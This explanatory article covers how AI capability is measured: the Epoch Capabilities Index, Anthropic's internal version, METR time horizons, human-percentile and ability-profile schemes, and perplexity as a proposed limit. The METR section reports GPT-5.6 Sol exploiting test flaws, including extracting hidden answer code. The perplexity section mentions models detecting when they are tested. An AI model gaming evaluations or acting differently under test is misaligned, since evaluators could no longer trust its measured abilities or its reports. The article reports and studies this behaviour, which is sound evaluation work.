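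The comparison depends on the third model and on the assumed discrimination. If Y had α = 0.5, the third model would lie 2 units below Y, and the new model would be 4 units ahead. If scores had no noise, a second linking model would be enough to determine Y's discrimination, because its position on X and its score on Y would give another equation. Real scores are noisy, so more linking models are needed.

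A link between two sets of tests is weak if few models have taken tests from both, or if the models that have done so scored close to 0% or 100%. With α = 1, an increase from 50% to 51% raises a model's estimated capability by 0.04 units, but an increase from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7. If the third model should have scored 98% on X but got 99% because of a lucky guess, its estimated capability would be 0.7 units too high. The estimated difficulty of Y and the estimated capability of every model tested only on Y would also be 0.7 units too high.

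Only more overlap between the two sets can expose that mistake. Running more models on Y alone would not, because the mistake shifts all of them by the same amount.

Differences in testing conditions can weaken a link too. Ho and colleagues combined Epoch AI's own tests with results from outside testers, who generally used different scaffolds for different models. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. If the linking model had a better scaffold on Y than on X, Y would look easier than it is, and the models tested only on Y would look weaker. Using a coding specialist to link a general test to a coding test would have a similar effect.

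Difficulty estimates are also less reliable for new, very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most models scored near the bottom of the curve, where a hard test and an extremely hard one produce similar scores.

### Choosing the zero and the unit

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same number δ to both changes nothing:

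(C + δ) − (D + δ) = C − D

Stretching the scale makes no difference either, as long as discrimination shrinks to match. If we multiply every C and D by a positive number k and divide every α by k, then

(α/k) × (kC − kD) = α(C − D)

In the earlier example, the benchmark could have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, with the models at 2 and −1. It could equally have a difficulty of 130 and a discrimination of 0.1, with the models at 150 and 120. Both versions predict scores of 88% and 27%, so test results cannot decide between them, and somebody has to choose the scale's zero and unit.

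Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead used two models as anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's two scores differ only because the scales differ.

The paper gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 1.81. If that version is the anchor and nothing but the scale has changed, the conversion is

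ECI = 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

This conversion is only approximate, because Epoch AI has since added data and changed its method, but it shows which comparisons stay the same on both scales. GPT-5's capability is 1.46 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the original scale and 1.15 times on the public one, so neither ratio is meaningful. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to about 125. On both scales, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is four times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

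The numbers thus have the form of an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, but equal distances on it do not necessarily reflect equal differences in capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes absolute ECI values as "meaningless by themselves".

### The data behind the index

Ho and colleagues' original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. The average model had results from seven or eight benchmarks, and the researchers left out models with three or fewer. Epoch AI's current rule is stricter. It requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation, so that each model has several results from the informative part of the curve.

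The ECI leaves out tests that produce only Elo ratings, since its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Some of the scores it includes come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but these steps help less when a developer has optimised a model for the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

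In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that the ECI ranked 198 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second at 160. That lead is small, since one ECI point raises the expected score by at most about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places by November, although neither met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

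The error bars have changed along with the method. Ho and colleagues measured how far they could move one model's estimated capability before the total error in the fit grew by 5%. This range shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies inside it. Epoch AI now reports a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Epoch AI fixed the scores of the two anchor models, so they have no error bars. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

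Such an interval does not account for the choice of benchmarks. Nobody assigns weights by hand in the ECI, but this choice has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much, even though the answers would be the same. This happens because they fit the average score on each benchmark instead of the results on individual questions, which many testers don't publish.

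*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent project, shows how such choices affect the results. It uses a larger set of benchmarks, drops eight that people find easy, and adds human results. It also treats each thinking-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker, whereas Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. Its values differ from Epoch AI's even though it keeps the anchors at 130 and 150.

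For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found that predictions based on one number per model accounted for, on average, about 81% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.81). The errors followed a pattern. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images, so a single number leaves out some real differences between models.

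Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as Epoch AI would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company wanted to see whether its models were improving faster than before, which is relevant to its threshold for automated AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had similarly used the public index to look for a speed-up in 2024.

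The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models and evaluations connect the internal results to the outside ones, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. An error in this connection could leave the gaps between the scores of Anthropic's own models almost unchanged while moving all of those scores up or down relative to OpenAI's.

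Similar numbers on the two indices can therefore be misleading. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on the public ECI, while jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a third-party summary of the system card, gives an AECI of 161.29 for Mythos 5, a related model with looser safeguards. One match does not show that the scales agree, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same reading at −40 but differ at every other temperature.

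Anthropic did not publish the AECI values as a table, so outsiders have had to read them off a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values extracted this way. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives readings of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview, released two months later. In a passage of the Opus 4.7 system card, quoted in a comment on the second article, Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. That gap equals about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

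The error bars on Mythos Preview's score are large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method captures some of the uncertainty about which tests to include, which an interval based on a fixed suite would miss. But every refit uses tests that Anthropic already tracks, and the company names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. Anthropic estimated that its models were improving at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it split the trend.

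## How are levels defined by comparison with people?

A newcomer can learn very little from a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the index's zero and unit are conventions. Several groups have tried to make levels easier to understand by comparing AI systems with people. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, uses people's working time, which it reports as a time horizon. Others use percentiles of skilled adults, or the range of mental abilities that psychologists test in people.

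### Building a time horizon

METR first chooses a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every task is self-contained, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the easiest tasks, which include factual questions about a programming language, take people a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, which takes programmers about eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing stock trades without changing what it does.

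METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. These baseliners are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, if two people succeed in 2 hours and 8 hours, t is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of staff who checked the task.

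Next, the AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the logistic curve from the previous section, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long people take to do a task, whereas Epoch AI has to infer it from AI models' scores. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

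Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6. A task that takes people 240 minutes is two doublings longer, so

P = σ(0.6 × (log₂ 60 − log₂ 240)) = σ(0.6 × (−2)) = σ(−1.2) ≈ 23%

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 60 / 2^2.31 ≈ 12 minutes. A model with the same one-hour 50% horizon but β = 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who can't easily check the model's work.

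A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

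### The estimates so far

METR published its first version in March 2025, using 170 tasks and more than 800 timed attempts by people. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, compared with about 17 for one that doubles every 89 days.

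Some of that change came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

These are METR's estimates on the 228-task suite, with the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 taken from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

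| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
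| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

In November 2026, METR published an update with tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in its title that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

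### When the hard tasks run out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the suite, and METR has to extend the curve to estimate it. If the longest tasks take 30 hours and β stays at 0.6, a model that succeeds on 70% of them has an estimated horizon of about 80 hours, while one that succeeds on 80% has an estimated horizon of about 149 hours. With only ten tasks of that length, one extra success is enough to move the estimate from 80 to 149 hours.

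METR's real suite is nearly this fragile. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which lowered the 14.5-hour estimate to about 12. Estimates are more stable at the 80% level, where the suite still has plenty of tasks. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that growth has sped up, but readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6, a big jump on the 50% chart, is close to the existing trend line on the 80% chart.

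Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a wide interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmarks and the long-run trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

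Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had timed people on only five, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Another group handled the same shortage by adding imaginary benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, too many for a good fit, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones with human times from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score 0% on all of them. They disclose this and call the result a rough estimate, but the upper end of such a curve comes from the assumption.

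METR has also started to rely on other kinds of evidence. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. The November update also covers work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, though Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Human time is hard to define for such a task, because two researchers can each spend a week on it and produce one good evaluation and one worthless one.

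### How long is a task?

How long a task takes depends heavily on what the person doing it already knows. METR staff were about ten times faster than hired baseliners on some of METR's own tasks. The baseliners come to each task fresh, much as a freelancer or new employee would, and METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in a familiar job. If everyone were ten times faster on every task, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 1.6-hour horizon, even though the model itself had not changed.

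The growth rate is much safer. If the true length of every task is c times METR's figure, then every model's horizon is also c times larger, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

An error changes the doubling time only if it varies with the length of the task. Otherwise, it moves all the models up or down a logarithmic chart by the same amount, so the doubling time stays the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on the human times by varying them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

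METR also averages only the successful attempts, which can make its time estimates too low. Suppose a third person in the earlier example gave up after 10 hours. Even if they had finished at that moment, the average would have risen from 4 hours to about 5.4. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Another possible bias remains untested because METR hasn't published the data. If stronger baseliners tended to take on the harder tasks, METR has underestimated the time for long tasks more than for short ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

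The choice of work makes a larger difference than any of this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into METR's units and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work. The exact ratio is unreliable because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. But METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A figure such as "a 16-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete without the kind of task and the kind of person it refers to.

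### Does human time predict difficulty for AI?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They also drew up a checklist for any scale that anchors AI capability to an outside measure such as human time. In paraphrase, it asks:

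1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's capability account for the results?
3. Does the outside measure mean the same thing on every task, and have the evaluators measured it well?
4. Does it predict which tasks AI systems solve?
5. Does an equal step in the measure correspond to an equal step in difficulty all along the scale?

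Nguyen and Fithian test only the last two and assume the answer to the first three is yes. The third assumption is generous, because METR has only about four human attempts per task and uses expert estimates for 29% of tasks.

Across the suite as a whole, the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model succeeds at it. But this finding is about software tasks. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding, and another group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

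The fifth question has a less comfortable answer. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, and it came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. (Whether doubling a horizon ever amounts to doubling a capability is a further question.)

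They tested the curve by hiding some families of tasks, fitting it to the rest and predicting the hidden results. It predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat stretch has little effect on current estimates. It does affect the historical trend, because part of the rapid growth in those years occurred in a range where longer tasks were only slightly harder.

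Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model, much as the item response models behind the ECI do, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the study's own time horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on this suite that happens to be labeled in hours. The suite they studied ended at 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond that.

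### Percentiles of skilled adults

An older approach rates a system by how many people it outperforms, without measuring time. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known version in *Levels of AGI* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They rated performance and breadth separately, so a chess program could rank very high as a narrow system.

| Level | Standard | Their examples among narrow systems |
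|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The writing aid Grammarly |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish and AlphaZero (chess) |

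"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging and placed no general system at a higher level. To count as Competent, a general system would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The paper didn't list those tasks, so its scheme names the levels but leaves others to work out how to measure them.

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill being tested. For English writing, they are literate adults who are fluent in English. Without this restriction, almost any program that can write a sentence of Welsh would outperform most people at Welsh. But the restriction also lets an evaluator raise or lower a system's level by changing who counts as skilled. OpenAI's biology cut-offs, some of which rest on a dozen or so experts, have the same weakness.

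Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. AlphaZero and Stockfish are both Superhuman in the table, yet AlphaZero won their 2017 match without losing any of the 100 games. Time horizons postpone this problem because tasks can always be made longer, but only while evaluators can find people to complete them.

### A profile of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues tried to make the general levels measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To score this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. They selected ten of its abilities and weighted each at 10% to reward breadth.

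| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The totals depend on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. GPT-5 would score 44% if long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63% if memory storage were left out. No weighting would reverse the order of these two models, because GPT-5 scores at least as high on every ability.

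A deeper objection is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in a language model. Psychologists can use a short vocabulary test to estimate a person's verbal ability because people who know rare words also tend to read and write well. A language model learned in a completely different way, so it may do well on the sample tasks but fail at the related tasks they stand for in people. Defenders can reply that Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory of human abilities as a checklist, to stop evaluators from overlooking whole areas such as memory. The zero for memory storage is informative whether or not AI systems have human mental faculties. This reply supports reporting the profile of scores, but it is a weaker defence of the total, because adding up the rows assumes that each one is a fair sample of a broad ability.

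Critics can also ask why a machine should have to do things the human way. A model with a very long input window can reread its notes instead of remembering them, and one with a search engine needs to know fewer facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide real gaps. Rereading everything is slow and takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't let a model build up experience over months as an employee does. This limitation may matter if the system is meant to replace a colleague, but not if it only has to summarise a contract.

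The ceiling on each row creates the opposite problem. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved new theorems would gain nothing there. A ceiling is reasonable when defining what it means to match an educated adult, but it makes the score a poor guide to danger. A system could be far better than any human at finding software flaws and still get a middling total. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total, because a system with full marks everywhere except memory storage would score 90% but forget everything it learned on the job.

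## Can text prediction serve as a shared limit?

Measuring time horizons or profiles of human abilities requires someone to write harder tasks as models improve. Text prediction has a much higher ceiling, so a company can use the same test for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's results on such a test and proposes that AI developers use this kind of measurement to agree on limits. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measurement works well as a research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit.

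### Measuring surprise

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. In the second stage, which is mostly reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures only what the model learned in pretraining.

To measure it, testers take a text the model has not seen and look up the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model gives some probability p to "chocolate", and its surprise is −ln p. The loss is the average surprise over all N pieces of the text:

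L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The surprise is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The unit is the nat, from "natural logarithm".

Perplexity is e^L, the exponential of the loss L. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely pieces. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is L itself. A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

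Prediction is also a form of compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a piece of text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that piece, so better predictions produce smaller files. At a loss of 0.76 nats, each piece takes about 1.1 bits on average. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor, and he thinks most of what AI systems can do comes from this one process. The intuition is that a model can't predict the last line of a computer program well unless it has inferred something about what the program does.

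### Why figures from two companies do not compare

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each company has its own tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same text and each accumulates 1,000 nats of surprise. If one company's tokeniser cuts the text into 500 tokens and the other's into 400, the losses are

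1,000 / 500 = 2.0  and  1,000 / 400 = 2.5

The perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, although the two models predicted the text equally well.

Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokens is easy.

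Testers can divide the total surprise by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, because a tokeniser doesn't change how many bytes a text contains. If the text in the example is 4,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.25 nats per byte.

Testers would still need a shared text. OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code and Anthropic on its own, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model could have a loss of 0.2 nats per byte on one company's files and 0.3 on the other's. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code if they were trained on similar code.

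According to oaoage, Kaplan holds that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values. But the slopes also depend on the tokeniser. A company whose tokeniser produces twice as many tokens will report half the loss and half the yearly fall in loss. Percentage changes avoid this problem only if the company keeps the same tokeniser throughout.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser cut code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new tokens. GPT-4o would then be an improvement of nearly 6% over GPT-4, although the uncorrected figures show almost no progress.

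### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki bases his case for perplexity on what OpenAI saw happen as its models' perplexity fell. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could usefully reason in writing before it answered, which made later reasoning models possible. Large advances in hacking and mathematics came below 0.8. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing "one after the other" in a company chat thread.

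He expects more "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and he suspects nobody is testing for them yet. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He also expects today's methods of checking models to work less well, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone. He hasn't put a number on the first limit or said who would decide whether a developer had met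 the milestone.

One argument for using loss is that computing power, an obvious alternative, has become a poor guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the state of the art. A cap on computing power does little to restrain a company that keeps finding ways to do more with the same amount, whereas a cap on loss would cover those gains if they came in pretraining.

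Pachocki names four problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the fact that perplexity isn't tied to any task. A safety team can't tell from a value of 0.69 whether the model can help someone make a virus. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's list of the capabilities that appeared at each value was made afterwards, and the forecast for the next window extrapolates from it.

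The third problem is that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Letting a model reason in writing makes it far more capable but doesn't change its perplexity, because testers record the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to the next token without any written reasoning first.

The fourth is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Even a perfect predictor couldn't guess the name a programmer will pick for a new variable. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

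loss = unavoidable surprise in the text + extra surprise due to the model's mistakes

If the unavoidable part is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the extra surprise, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the unavoidable part is 0.30, the same fall reduces it by only about a sixth, from 0.46 to 0.38. A limit of 0.70 might therefore permit a small further step or a very large one, and we can't determine which from the published curve.

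### A sudden acceleration

OpenAI's data cover 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the data for METR by release date and fitted two straight lines, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

If the recent steep decline continues, a model starting from 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 in five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take about three years.

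In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the bend. OpenAI struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then came a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as bringing together two years of research. On this account, the flat stretch and the steep one would both reflect a single delayed improvement. gw isn't certain of this, but treats it as the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

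GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91, and by November 2026 OpenAI had a model at 0.76. The loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, nearly twice the earlier rate but only about a quarter of the recent one. If gw is right, this average may predict future losses better than either line, which would put the window roughly one and a half to two years away.

The bend could also come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that this explains the curve, and a small text alone seems unlikely to produce a run of improvements in the same direction. Testing on a larger text and reporting values per byte would settle the question more easily than argument.

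### Good for forecasting

Researchers had reasons to take loss seriously long before Pachocki's post. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. For models like these, loss was a better guide to performance than size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular value, after which performance rose.

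Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining, which lets a company find out early whether a costly training run is going well. This only requires the relationship between loss and capability to be stable across models that one company builds by similar methods. If the forecast is wrong, the company wastes some money and corrects the forecast.

Even without any manipulation, a model can have a lower loss than another and still answer fewer questions correctly, because loss also depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. Model B gives the right answer 0.99 on nine questions and 0.1 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.24.

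In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proved a related theorem about transformers, the standard design for language models. Under fairly general conditions, if such a model predicts some sequence confidently and correctly, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. For example, if a model copying a 1,000-digit number gives a probability of 0.999 to each of 999 correct digits and 0.01 to the remaining correct digit, its average loss is about 0.006, which is nearly perfect, but it gets the number wrong. Low perplexity therefore cannot certify a particular answer. The theorem doesn't show that loss is a bad guide on average, and OpenAI's record suggests that it has been quite a good one.

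### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan's main evidence against using loss alone as a limit comes from OpenAI's own models. He compares their losses with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. These are the figures that oaoage gives from his article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
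| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

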